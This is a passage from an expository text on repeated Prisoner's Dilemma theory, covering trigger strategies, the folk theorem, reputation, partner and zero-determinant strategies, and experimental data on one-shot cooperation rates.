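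With other payoffs, the gain is T − R and the loss per later round is R − P. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, measure payoffs in units of R − P, so that the gain from defecting on a cooperator becomes g = (T − R)/(R − P) and the loss from cooperating with a defector becomes ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). In these terms, two Grim players are in equilibrium if

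δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the standard example g is 1, so the threshold is 1/2. In the game of the two caps g is 1/2, so the threshold is 1/3. No other strategies can keep both players cooperating in every round at a lower δ, because a player who has defected can always get at least P per round by continuing to defect, so no punishment can be harsher than Grim's.

Grim's threat is also credible. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies must remain in equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. If nobody has defected yet, the calculation above applies. If somebody has, both players will defect forever, and defecting is the best response to a partner who will defect whatever happens. The player who defected first must also keep defecting instead of returning to cooperation, as Rasmusen (2005) notes in *Reputation and Repeated Games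 with Symmetric Information*.

The same cooperative act that lowers a player's payoff in a one-shot game can raise it in a repeated game. In the one-shot standard example, a player who cooperates gives up 1 or 2, depending on what the other does. In the repeated game with δ at 3/4, a player gains 4 by cooperating with a Grim player. Each cooperative act is part of a best response to the other player's strategy, so even a completely selfish player would choose it.

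Grim can sustain cooperation in groups too. In the public goods game with endowments of 10, 10 and 20, suppose the players contribute everything until someone holds back, and nothing after that. Players 1 and 2 each get 24 per round by contributing. Either could get 28 once by withholding, and 10 per round from then on, so contributing is worthwhile if δ is at least (28 − 24)/(28 − 10) = 2/9. Player 3 could get 32 once and then 20 per round, and needs a δ of at least 2/3. If everyone contributed 10 instead, the total payoff would be lower, but the threshold would be only 1/3 for all three players.

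### Tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy became famous when it won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

A player facing tit-for-tat can defect once and then return to cooperating. In the standard example, the player earns 5, then 0 while the other player retaliates, then 3 in every later round. Compared with steady cooperation, the player gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in the next, so defecting once brings no net gain if 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least 2/3. Defecting every second round has the same threshold, while defecting forever has a threshold of 1/2, as it does against Grim. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. In general, δ must be at least both g/(1 + g) and g/(1 + ℓ).

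Tit-for-tat has a problem once someone has defected. Suppose Row defects in one round, perhaps by mistake, while Column cooperates. Under tit-for-tat, Column defects in the next round while Row cooperates, and they keep swapping roles forever. From the first retaliation, Column gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). If Column overlooked the defection and cooperated, both would cooperate from then on, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). Retaliating is at least as good only if δ is at most 2/3, but tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 2/3 to deter the defection in the first place.

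The only remaining value is δ = 2/3, where tit-for-tat fails after both players have just defected. It makes them defect for ever, which is worth 3 to each. A player who cooperated once instead would get 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 6. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect at any δ in the standard example.

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) show in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit-for-tat is subgame perfect exactly when g and ℓ both equal δ/(1 − δ). In the game of the two caps, g and ℓ are both 1/2, so this holds only when δ is 1/3. They also prove that if either player uses a strategy that, like tit-for-tat, responds only to the other player's past actions, the only subgame perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in δ is for both to defect in every round.

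### Milder punishments

Grim is credible, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Players can instead punish a defection by both defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then returning to cooperation. The punishment restarts if anyone departs from this plan. In the standard example, one round of punishment is never enough, because it lowers the defector's later payoff by only 2δ, against a gain of 2. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. With three rounds the threshold falls to about 0.54, close to Grim's. These strategies are subgame perfect, because a player who cooperates while the other is defecting gains nothing and prolongs the punishment.

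Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a punishment may also lack credibility because it hurts both players, who may then renegotiate and drop it. After a defection, two Grim players each earn 1 per round forever, and both would rather return to cooperating and earn 3. But if they expect to do so, defection goes unpunished and neither has a reason to cooperate. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such punishments because it tests only whether one player can gain by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Maskin show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

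In the standard example, the players can avoid the problem by using a punishment that benefits the victim. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 5 in that round, so has no reason to cancel the punishment. The offender gets 0, but refusing would gain only 1 and delay the return to 3 by a round. This arrangement is subgame perfect if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold at which tit-for-tat becomes a Nash equilibrium.

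### The folk theorem

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, extended the reasoning behind Grim to other games and outcomes. The result covers any average payoffs that the players can reach, if necessary by switching between outcomes over time, and that give every player more than some equilibrium of the one-shot game does. If δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those averages. The players follow the agreed pattern until someone departs from it, and then play that one-shot equilibrium forever. Such results are called "folk theorems" because their origins are unclear.

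The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* derives the minimum δ needed to sustain payoffs that players can reach by doing the same thing in every round. If a player gets v per round by complying, could get d once by deviating, and gets u per round in the one-shot equilibrium, δ must be at least (d − v)/(d − u). For mutual cooperation in the standard example, this minimum is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The theorem covers a wide range of outcomes, some of them not very cooperative. In the standard example, each player only needs to average more than 1. The players could take turns defecting on each other, which gives them about 2.5 each when δ is close to 1. They could also come close to the lopsided contract described earlier, with nearly 4⅓ for Row and slightly more than 1 for Column. Column would accept this because the alternative is 1.

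Taking turns exploiting each other is easier to sustain than constant cooperation. A player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up only 1 by not defecting, and can expect 5 in the next round if there is one. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/4. When δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, two players can sustain taking turns but not cooperation in every round.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a stronger version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For two players, the payoffs need only exceed each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. Both versions give the same result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the minimax payoff and the one-shot equilibrium payoff are both P.

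The two theorems give different results in the earlier market, where the price is 12 minus the firms' combined output. Each firm earns 16 in the one-shot equilibrium, but either can hold the other's profit to zero by flooding the market. Suppose the first firm produces 6 and the second 3, so the price is 3 and they earn 18 and 9. Friedman's theorem doesn't cover this outcome, because the second firm earns less than in the one-shot equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin's does, because both firms earn more than zero. If either firm departs from the arrangement, both flood the market for one round and then return to it. If either refuses to flood, the punishment starts again. Refusing gains nothing, since the other firm has already driven the price to zero. The second firm has no reason to depart from the arrangement, because 3 is its most profitable output when the first produces 6. The first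 could raise its profit to 20.25 by producing 4.5, but it would lose 18 in the next round, so the arrangement holds if δ is at least 1/8.

With three or more players, the stronger theorem needs a further condition, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players each choose between two options, and all get 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, because the two who punish lose as much as the third and nobody can reward them separately.

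At every δ, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also has an equilibrium in which both players always defect. If Column will defect whatever Row does, Row can only lose by cooperating. A high δ therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Rasmusen goes further, calling it "meaningless" to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a subgame perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game.

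When δ is known, the theory does rule out some outcomes. In the standard example, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round if δ is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium players will choose. To predict that, theorists need another principle, such as how risky cooperation is when a player is unsure of the other's strategy.

### When the players know the last round

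All of these equilibria depend on players having future cooperation to lose. Suppose instead that the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 no later round remains, so both defect. In round 99 they know that they will both defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so cooperating would gain them nothing later, and they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and to each earlier round back to round 1. Each player therefore gets a total of 100, when cooperating in every round would have given each of them 300.

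Defecting in every round is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, and so also the only subgame perfect one. Rasmusen shows this by looking only at what the players actually do in equilibrium. They can't cooperate in the last round, because a player who did would gain by defecting instead. Since they are certain to defect there, the same argument applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Some Nash equilibria do include plans to cooperate, but only after histories that never occur.

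Backward induction can still work when the players don't know exactly when the game will end. If the game will stop at some unknown time but certainly by round 100, the players know that round 100 will be the last if they reach it, so the induction can start there. Cooperation needs the game to have a substantial chance of continuing after every round, as in the model with a constant δ.

The argument also relies on the one-shot game having a single equilibrium. *Repeated Games* includes a two-round game whose one-shot version has two equilibria, one worth 5 to Row and the other worth 1. Row can accept 3 in the first round, even though 5 is available, because the players will then choose the equilibrium worth 5 in the second. If Row takes 5 in the first round, they will choose the equilibrium worth 1, so Row gets 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 3 + 5 = 8. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one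 equilibrium, so the players can't reward cooperation this way.

Many people reasonably doubt backward induction for long games. Even after Column has cooperated for 50 rounds, the argument requires Row to be certain that Column will defect in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to relax such assumptions, including letting players ignore small gains. If both play Grim for 100 rounds, each earns 300, and the most either could gain by deviating is 2, by defecting in the last round. Players who ignore gains that small can cooperate in every round.

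Another way to make cooperation an equilibrium in a finite game is to weaken what the players know about its length. Backward induction needs the number of rounds to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge is enough for a finite game to have cooperative Nash equilibria.

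### A small doubt about the other player

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) still assume that the players know which round is last, but no longer assume that each knows what kind of player the other is. Column thinks Row is probably an ordinary selfish player, but that there is a small chance Row can only play tit-for-tat.

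Three rounds of the two caps game (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) are enough to show how this works, although with so few rounds the doubt has to be large. Say Column thinks the two types equally likely. In equilibrium, the players act as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish Row | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Tit-for-tat Row | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
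| Column | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

A selfish Row gets 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. If Row defected in the first round, that would reveal Row's type, and Column would defect from then on, so Row would get only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A selfish Row therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat for a while. Column gets 10 if Row is the tit-for-tat type and 4 if not, an average of 7, and no other plan gives Column more than 6.5.

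In longer games, a much smaller doubt has the same effect. Column can cooperate until Row defects, then defect for the rest of the game. This risks a small, fixed loss if Row is selfish, but the gain if Row is the tit-for-tat type grows with the number of rounds left. With enough rounds left, the possible gain outweighs the loss, however unlikely that type is. A selfish Row would lose many rounds of cooperation by defecting while Column is cooperating, so Row imitates tit-for-tat until fairly near the end.

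Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on Column's initial doubt but not on the length of the game. In the standard example, if Column initially believes with probability θ that Row is the tit-for-tat type, a selfish Row is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/θ rounds remain. When θ is 10%, that threshold is 62 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds Row plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 938. When θ is 1%, the threshold is 602 rounds, so the formula guarantees nothing for a game of 100 rounds. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose.

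Cooperation can arise even when Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because doing so is profitable.

Whether doubt leads to cooperation depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose Column suspects that Row prefers mutual cooperation to defecting on a cooperator, while both know that Column doesn't. Both then defect in every round, just as they would without the doubt. If each suspects this of the other, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds, but also one in which they don't.

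Fudenberg and Maskin used this sensitivity to prove another folk theorem. In a long enough two-player game, a theorist can obtain approximately any average payoffs above the minimax level by choosing what the unlikely type would do, however small that type's probability. The reputation model therefore predicts cooperation partly because its unlikely type plays tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin still see some use in the approach, since one can argue about which kinds of irrationality are plausible. A player who returns cooperation for cooperation is more plausible than many of the types that would support other outcomes.

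## Measuring how cooperative a repeated-game strategy is

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round as long as neither makes a mistake, and so do two Grim players. Both pairs play identically in those rounds, so their α scores would be the same. The strategies differ in how they respond to a defection. In the table below, both players use the same strategy, and Row defects once by accident. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with Row's action first.

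| Both players use | Round of the mistake | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Grim | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |

A win-stay lose-shift player starts by cooperating, repeats its last action if it earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. It therefore cooperates after any round in which both players did the same thing and defects after any other. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that the strategy did unexpectedly well in simulations where strategies mutated and competed.

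The four strategies also fare differently against someone who always defects. In the standard example, a player who always cooperates gets 0 in every round. Tit-for-tat and Grim players get 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. A win-stay lose-shift player keeps trying to restore cooperation, so their payoff alternates between 0 and 1.

### Cooperation when players make mistakes

One way to measure how cooperative a strategy is is to have it play against itself for a very long time, with each player taking the wrong action with a small probability e in each round. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) defines a player's cooperation rate as the long-run share of rounds in which that player cooperates. Because players make mistakes, this rate doesn't depend on how the game began, at least for strategies that depend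 only on a fixed number of recent rounds.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates either by correctly copying cooperation or by miscopying a defection. If two such players cooperate at a long-run rate c, then c = (1 − e)c + e(1 − c), whose only solution is c = 1/2. The error rate e doesn't affect this result, but the players take longer to reach it when mistakes are rarer. In the long run, all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages 2.25 in the standard example, the same as if both tossed coins.

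Once either of two Grim players defects by mistake, both cooperate only by mistake, so their long-run cooperation rate equals the error rate, e. Two players who always defect have the same rate. Many papers use a version of Grim that depends only on the last round. In that version, two simultaneous mistakes can restart cooperation, which raises the rate to about 1.5e.

When both players use win-stay lose-shift, a mistake leads to three defections, one in the round of the mistake and two in the next. If each player makes a mistake with probability e in each round, the two make about 2e mistakes per round between them, so each defects in about 3e of the rounds. If e is 1%, each cooperates about 97% of the time.

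In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) list the cooperation rates of all 16 strategies that depend only on the previous round and never randomise. As mistakes become rare, the rate approaches 1 for just three: always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that defects only after both players have defected. Of these, only win-stay lose-shift can be an equilibrium in the games they study.

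This strategy is not an equilibrium in the standard example because it punishes a defection for only one round, which the previous section showed is too mild at every δ below 1. For it to be an equilibrium, R + δR must be at least T + δP. In the game of the two caps, where T is 4, this holds when δ is at least 1/2.

| Strategy | Long-run cooperation rate, e = 1% | Rate when δ = 0.9, e = 1% | Equilibrium in the standard example, without mistakes |
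|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 99% | 99% | Never |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 97% | Not at any δ below 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 92% | δ at least 2/3 |
| Grim | 1% | 84% | δ at least 1/2 |
| Always defect | 1% | 1% | Every δ |

The long-run cooperation rate can understate how much players cooperate in short games. When δ is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average and often ends before anyone defects by mistake, so even Grim players cooperate most of the time.

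Subgame perfection also matters more when players make mistakes, because mistakes can produce any history. Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect at any δ in the standard example, while Grim remains an equilibrium if δ is above 1/2 and mistakes are rare enough.

Players can recover from mistakes and still deter defection. The two-round punishment from the previous section deters defection once δ reaches about 0.62, and players using it still cooperate about 95% of the time with a 1% mistake rate.

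### Partners and rivals

Self-play leaves out how a strategy does against other strategies. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, classify strategies by what they guarantee against every possible opponent, including opponents who remember the whole game. Payoffs here are averages per round, with later rounds weighted by δ. The definitions are:

- A **nice** strategy is one whose user is never the first to defect.
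- A **partner** strategy is a nice strategy such that, whatever the opponent does, if the user's average is below R, so is the opponent's.
- A **rival** strategy (Hilbe and colleagues say "competitive") is one whose user averages at least as much as the opponent, whatever the opponent does.

When two players both use a partner strategy, neither is ever the first to defect, so they cooperate in every round and each averages R. In a game where R exceeds the average of T and S, neither can gain by switching strategies. Their average payoffs can't add up to more than 2R, so if Column switched and averaged more than R, Row would average less than R. But by the definition of a partner strategy, if Row averages less than R, so does Column. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium with full cooperation.

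Akin had already studied the same idea for endless games without discounting in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), and called such strategies "good". A player using a good strategy cooperates in the first round and after every round of mutual cooperation. If the opponent's average payoff is at least R, both players must average exactly R. Akin's weaker "Nash type" requires only that the opponent never average more than R.

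Win-stay lose-shift is of Nash type without being good. With the standard payoffs and no discounting, an opponent who always defects alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3. Cooperating would also pay 3, so the opponent gains nothing by defecting, but the win-stay lose-shift player averages only 1/2. The player therefore relies on an indifferent opponent choosing to cooperate. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines partners more loosely, as nice strategies that can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't rule out strategies with this weakness.

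Hilbe and colleagues prove that two opponents are enough to test whether a nice strategy is a partner, if the strategy depends only on the previous round. One opponent always defects, and the other defects in the first round and after mutual cooperation but otherwise cooperates. In the standard example, Grim is a partner if δ is above 1/2 and tit-for-tat if δ is above 2/3. If any nice strategy that depends only on the previous round is a partner at a given δ, Grim is too.

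A player can be somewhat more forgiving and still use a partner strategy. Generous tit-for-tat is like tit-for-tat but forgives a defection with probability q. By the same test, it is a partner in the standard example when q is below 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 1/6 when δ is 4/5. If q is 1/10 and the mistake rate is 1%, two players using it cooperate about 92% of the time. However, it has the same problem with subgame perfection as tit-for-tat because it also responds only to the other player's actions.

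Whether a strategy counts as a partner depends on the opponent's payoffs, which determine how tempting defection is. Akin (2015), in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that a player must therefore estimate how much the opponent values each outcome. A very forgiving player could easily misjudge these values.

#### Why a partner can't be a rival

A rival must never be the first to cooperate. If a player does so, an opponent who always defects gets T in that round while the player gets S, does at least as well as the player in every other round, and so finishes ahead. Tit-for-tat, for example, loses to always defect by 5 in total, all of it in the first round. Since a partner must never be the first to defect, and a player has to either cooperate or defect in the first round, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival when δ is below 1.

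This argument holds only if early losses affect a player's average payoff. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, note that in an endless game without discounting, a loss in one round does not affect the average, and tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival.

When players can make mistakes, it is difficult for a strategy to forgive an accidental defection without letting a deliberate defector get ahead. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for strategies that do this in endless games with rare mistakes. Among strategies that never randomise, they found no successful ones that look back one round, 8 out of 65,536 that look back two, and about 7 trillion that look back three (roughly one in 2.6 million).

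They single out one they call CAPRI, whose user does the following:

- cooperates after mutual cooperation;
- accepts punishment for a mistaken defection;
- punishes the other player's defection once;
- recovers cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection;
- defects in all other cases.

After a single mistake, the victim defects once while the offender cooperates, and both then return to cooperation. A deliberate defector soon triggers the last rule.

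Many strategies are neither partners nor rivals. Always cooperating is one example, because an opponent can get a payoff of 5 in every round by defecting. The two categories also don't measure whether one partner strategy is more cooperative than another.

### Strategies that fix how payoffs are shared

A finer measure comes from a family of strategies that Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered. A player who uses one of these zero-determinant strategies can force the two players' average payoffs onto a straight line, whatever the other player does. (The name comes from a determinant in the original proof.)

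A later, simpler proof counts how often Row switches between cooperating and defecting. Over a long game, Row must switch in each direction about equally often, because the two counts can differ by at most one. Row controls the probability of switching after each outcome, and can choose these probabilities so that the equality between the two counts becomes an equation about payoffs.

One of Press and Dyson's examples uses the standard payoffs without discounting. Row cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited and 7/26 after exploiting Column, and never after mutual defection. Write v(CC), v(CD) and v(DC) for the shares of rounds with each outcome, Row's action first. Row stops cooperating in 2/13 of the CC rounds and 1/2 of the CD rounds, and starts again after 7/26 of the DC rounds. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 26 gives

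4v(CC) + 13v(CD) = 7v(DC).

Each player's surplus is the amount by which their average payoff exceeds the mutual defection payoff of 1. Row's surplus is 2v(CC) − v(CD) + 4v(DC), and Column's is 2v(CC) + 4v(CD) − v(DC). The equation above holds exactly when Row's surplus is three times Column's. Column can change the size of the surpluses but not their ratio. Column's highest possible average payoff is about 1.91, which it gets by always cooperating, and Row then averages about 3.73.

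#### An extortionate and a generous example

Hilbe and colleagues (in the 2015 paper) extended these strategies to games with δ below 1 and wrote the line as

Column's average − κ = χ × (Row's average − κ),

where Row uses the zero-determinant strategy. The number κ is what the strategy earns against itself, and χ is the slope of the line. An extortionate strategy has κ = P and a slope between 0 and 1. A generous strategy has κ = R and a slope in the same range. (Press and Dyson's extortion factor is the inverse of this slope, so their factor of 3 corresponds to a slope of 1/3.)

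Two of their examples use the standard payoffs with δ = 4/5. In both, Row always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 1/8 after being exploited and 3/4 after exploiting Column, and never cooperates after mutual defection. The examples differ only in Row's first move, which is to defect in the extortionate strategy and to cooperate in the generous one. The table gives the resulting averages, with Row's first.

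| Column's strategy | Against extortionate Row | Against generous Row |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.50, 2.25 | 3, 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.38, 1.69 | 3, 3 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defecting first | 1, 1 | 1.97, 2.48 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 0.78, 1.89 |

The slope is 1/2 in both cases. With the extortionate strategy, Column's surplus over 1 is half of Row's, so Column gets a third of the joint surplus. With the generous strategy, Column's shortfall from 3 is half of Row's, so Row bears two thirds of the pair's loss from not cooperating fully. A slope of 1 would mean equal payoffs, but no zero-determinant strategy achieves this when δ is below 1. At a slope of 0, Row fixes Column's payoff.

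A slope of 1/2 can describe either a player who takes two thirds of the gains or one who takes two thirds of the losses, so the slope doesn't measure cooperation without κ. Both strategies give Column a reason to cooperate, because Column's payoff rises only when Row's does.

Press and Dyson conclude that an opponent who simply adjusts to raise their own payoff will eventually give in to extortion. An opponent who expects the extortioner to reconsider may refuse, as people refuse unfair offers in bargaining. Akin (2015) argues that the extortioner's threat is not credible, since a player who faces a good strategy can always do better by cooperating.

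If the extortionate Row and the generous Column from the two examples above meet, both lines must hold, so Row gets 2⅓ and Column gets 1⅔. Row could get 3 by cooperating, so Akin is right that Row loses by persisting. But if Row will never change, Column can raise its payoff to 2¼ by giving in. Extortion benefits only a player who can commit to it more firmly than the other can commit to refusing. It also does badly when it becomes common, because two extortioners get only 1 each.

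Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge that economists had another reason for scepticism, since trigger strategies like Grim could already induce a rational opponent to accept a lopsided division. Zero-determinant strategies go further by enforcing a linear relation between the players' payoffs even if the opponent is irrational or has unknown motives.

### Where the ratings disagree

The next table applies all three approaches to the standard example with δ = 4/5. The cooperation rates are for endless self-play as mistakes become very rare.

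| Strategy | Self-play cooperation rate | Partner or rival | Payoff line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | Neither | None |
| Two-round punishment | 1 | Partner | None |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/10 | 1 | Partner | None |
| Tit-for-tat | 1/2 | Partner | None |
| Generous zero-determinant | 0.3 | Partner | Slope 1/2, κ = 3 |
| Extortionate zero-determinant | 0.3 | Rival | Slope 1/2, κ = 1 |
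| Grim | 0 | Partner | None |
| Always defect | 0 | Rival | None |

Grim and always defect have the same cooperation rate, although Grim keeps cooperating with anyone who never defects, even by accident, and always defect offers no cooperation at all. Unlike Grim, win-stay lose-shift recovers from every accident, but at these payoffs a selfish opponent does better by exploiting it. The results differ because the partner test concerns incentives before anything has gone wrong, while the cooperation rate measures what happens afterwards.

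The two zero-determinant strategies differ only in their first move. They have the same long-run rate because endless play with mistakes removes the effect of that move. In a game with δ = 4/5 and no mistakes, two generous players always cooperate and two extortionate players never do, so the long-run rate is the wrong measure of how these strategies differ in games of this length.

Payoff lines are the most precise of the three measures but the least widely applicable. None of the familiar strategies in the table enforces one at this δ. Without discounting, tit-for-tat enforces a line with a slope of 1, because the two players then exploit each other equally often.

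The partner test and the cooperation rate work best together for choosing a strategy in the standard example. Two-round punishment does well on both and, unlike generous tit-for-tat, is subgame perfect. However, it requires players to remember more than the last round.

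## Experiments on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In many experiments with real money, a third to a half of the subjects cooperate when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with an anonymous stranger. Cooperating can't bring them any later gain, so both players should defect if they care only about their own earnings.

### How often people cooperate

David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies found that subjects in social dilemmas cooperated 47.4% of the time on average, with rates from 5% to 96.9%. That average includes repeated games and games in which the subjects could talk first. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma with more than 3,500 participants. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) collected 2,340 average cooperation rates from Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, with 229,528 participants. Because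 the experiments differ so much, these reviews are more useful for identifying what changes the cooperation rate than for estimating an overall average.

Individual experiments show more clearly how people play the one-shot game. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people made one choice each, and the payoff from mutual cooperation varied between sessions. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), 322 students and online workers played eight different games without learning any results until the end, and another 1,609 online workers played only one. In *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996), 40 students played 20 games and never met the same partner twice. *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers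 in Social Dilemmas* (Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens, 2018) used the same matching method for 80 people who played ten games.

| Experiment | Games per subject | T | R | P | S | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues | 1 | 7 | 3 to 6 | 2 | 1 | 23% to 60% |
| Gächter and colleagues, students | 8 | 600 or 800 | 500 | 200 or 400 | 20 to 180 | 28% to 49% |
| Same, online workers | 8 | 600 or 800 | 500 | 200 or 400 | 20 to 180 | 40% to 60% |
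| Same, online workers | 1 | 600 or 800 | 500 | 200 or 400 | 20 to 180 | 47% to 64% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 20 | 1000 | 800 | 350 | 0 | 38% in the first ten, 22% in the last ten |
| Ghidoni and colleagues | 10 | 210 | 150 | 68 | 30 | 18% |

A rough estimate of the cooperation rate in the standard example is 26% to 31%. Mengel's regression, which Gächter and colleagues reproduce, gives 31% and covers 73 games that subjects played once or with changing partners. Gächter and colleagues' own version gives 26% and keeps only the 36 games that meet the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma and have mutual cooperation as the social optimum. Neither regression explains much more than a third of the variation between games, so the true rate could easily be outside this range.

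### Which payoffs matter

A player might defect for fear of meeting a defector or to exploit a cooperator. Mengel measures risk as (P − S)/P and temptation as (T − R)/T, and finds that risk best explains why cooperation varies across one-shot games. In an article for LSE, Mengel illustrates this with a television game show in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If one steals, the other gets nothing whether they split or steal, so splitting carries no extra risk. Contestants split surprisingly often.

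But P and S are equal in that show, so it is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma. They are also equal in some of the games in Mengel's data. When Gächter and colleagues removed the games that broke either of their two conditions, the estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect, but the estimate itself was also close to zero.

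Their own experiments independently varied risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation, (R − P)/R. Each figure below is the average of the rates from four games.

| Subjects | Gain from mutual cooperation: low, high | Temptation: low, high | Risk: low, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, eight games each | 32%, 42% | 41%, 33% | 38%, 36% |
| Online workers, eight games each | 46%, 52% | 54%, 44% | 50%, 48% |
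| Online workers, one game each | 52%, 59% | 56%, 55% | 56%, 55% |

Only the gain from mutual cooperation had a significant effect in all three groups. Temptation mattered only to people who played several games and could compare them, and risk made almost no difference in any group.

Charness and colleagues found a larger effect when they raised R from 3 to 6 and left the other payoffs unchanged. The cooperation rate rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and then 60%. However, raising R also lowers the temptation to defect, so their design cannot separate the effect of a higher reward from that of a lower temptation. Raising R also changes the social optimum. A cooperator and a defector together earn 8, while two cooperators together earn 6 when R is 3 and 12 when R is 6.

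### New partners and experience

Subjects cooperate less as they gain experience, even when every game is with someone new. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, cooperation fell from 38% in the first ten games to 22% in the last ten. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, ran sessions of 32 to 36 periods with random rematching, and cooperation in their one-shot sessions approached zero.

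Many experimenters rematch subjects at random within a small group, so the same two people may meet again. Ghidoni and colleagues compared this method with one that rules out any repeat contact, direct or through other players. Subjects in groups of four cooperated 30% of the time, compared with 18% for those who were certain never to meet again. The gap was already about 20 percentage points in the first round, before subjects had any experience to react to. In groups of six, where meeting again was less likely, subjects cooperated 16% of the time.

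The same researchers found a similar pattern in 14 public goods experiments with 923 participants. Contributions were about 15 percentage points higher when the chance of meeting a group member again in the next round was above 20%. But Jin and colleagues found inconsistent evidence that the matching method affects cooperation. The most reliable figures for one-shot play still come from experiments in which people made a single choice or never met a partner twice.

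### Talking first

Talk is one of the most effective ways to raise cooperation, even though promises that nobody can enforce leave the payoffs unchanged and so should have no effect on players who care only about money. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009) combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of psychology. Jin and colleagues found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than any other feature they examined.

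*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States* covers 511 American studies, some with repeated games, conducted between 1956 and 2017 with 63,342 participants. Its estimate, adjusted for other differences between the studies, implies that letting players talk would raise a 40% cooperation rate to about 54%.

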